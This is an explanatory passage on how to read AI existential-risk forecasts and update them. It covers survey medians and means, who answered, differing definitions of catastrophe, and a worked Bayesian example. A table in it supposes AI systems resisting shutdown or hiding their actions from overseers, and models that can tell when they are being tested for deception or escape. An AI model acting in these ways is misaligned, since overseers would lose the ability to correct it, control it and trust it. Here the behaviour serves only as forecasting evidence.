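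The median and mean of the same answers can also give very different impressions. In the 2023 survey, researchers' answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Five people who answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 54% would produce the same two figures. When someone quotes only one, it is worth asking for the other.

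Survey results also depend on who answered. Before that public event at Harvard, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI's existential risk, so they were not typical of researchers or of people in general. People's preferences are also a poor guide to the probabilities they assign. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but a researcher could favor that whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

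Comparisons between forecasts often fail because the forecasts cover different events or dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside the panel's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The panel's definition of catastrophe includes any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so its chance of extinction must be lower than 2%, and the gap between the extinction forecasts is wider than the about twelvefold difference between these figures. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a warning from an Anthropic safety researcher that covers only the next ten years, which makes it more alarming than a 10% chance by 2100.

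The worked example needs the same care. Its 6% chance of extinction or lasting disaster lies between the panel's 2% and 10% for slow and rapid progress, but the panel was forecasting a catastrophe by 2100 that kills a tenth of humanity, which might not be permanent. If one in ten such catastrophes went on to kill everyone, which is a guess, the panel's figures would imply an extinction risk of 0.2% to 1%, lower than the example's illustrative 1.9%.

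### When to change the weights

A forecaster can prepare for new evidence by deciding in advance how likely it is in each case. Suppose they wonder whether AI agents will complete months-long research projects without help by 2030, and so speed up AI development itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a whole round of the panel on this subject, because some experts think it would lead to an explosion of capabilities. The forecaster gives it a 10% chance in the ordinary case, 30% in the industrial case and 60% in the unprecedented case. Its overall chance is then

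(0.5 × 10%) + (0.35 × 30%) + (0.15 × 60%) = 24.5%

If it happens by 2030, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the unprecedented case from 15% to 37% (0.15 × 60% / 24.5%). The industrial case rises to 43%, the ordinary case falls to 20%, and the extinction risk rises from 1.9% to 4.1%. If it doesn't happen by then, the unprecedented case falls to 8% and the extinction risk to 1.2%.

The two possible risks, weighted by their chances, average out to the original 1.9%, as they always must. A forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should therefore be more worried already, and one who would raise the forecast if the event happened should also be willing to lower it if the event didn't.

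Evidence about AI's abilities and economic effects mostly changes the weights. Evidence about safety mostly changes the risk within a case.

| Observation | What it should change |
|---|---|
| AI agents complete months-long research projects unaided, and AI development speeds up | Raises the unprecedented case, and the industrial case somewhat |
| Advanced economies grow by 5% a year or more for five years, without a recession to recover from | Raises the industrial and unprecedented cases |
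| The longest tasks that AI can reliably complete stop getting longer for two years | Raises the ordinary case |
| AI matches skilled people at most computer work, but productivity barely changes for years | Raises the ordinary case |
| AI systems in everyday use resist shutdown or hide their actions from the people in charge | Raises the risk within the industrial and unprecedented cases |
| Independent testers repeatedly fail to make new models deceive people or escape control | Lowers that risk, unless the models can tell that they are in a test |

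Some impressive news should barely change a forecast of AI outcomes. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the evaluation group METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. Progress was faster than the experts had expected, so forecasts of AI's abilities should rise. But rapid gains on software tests are also quite likely in the ordinary case, so they are weak evidence about which case we are in. Revenue may be more useful because it shows what customers will pay for. Forecasters were about right on test scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

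People may also adjust their forecasts too much after a frightening event. The panel's median expert put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. For a forecaster who shares that estimate, seeing such an event by then can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6. The event could raise or lower the risk of something worse, because some panelists expected such a warning to lead to protective rules in time.
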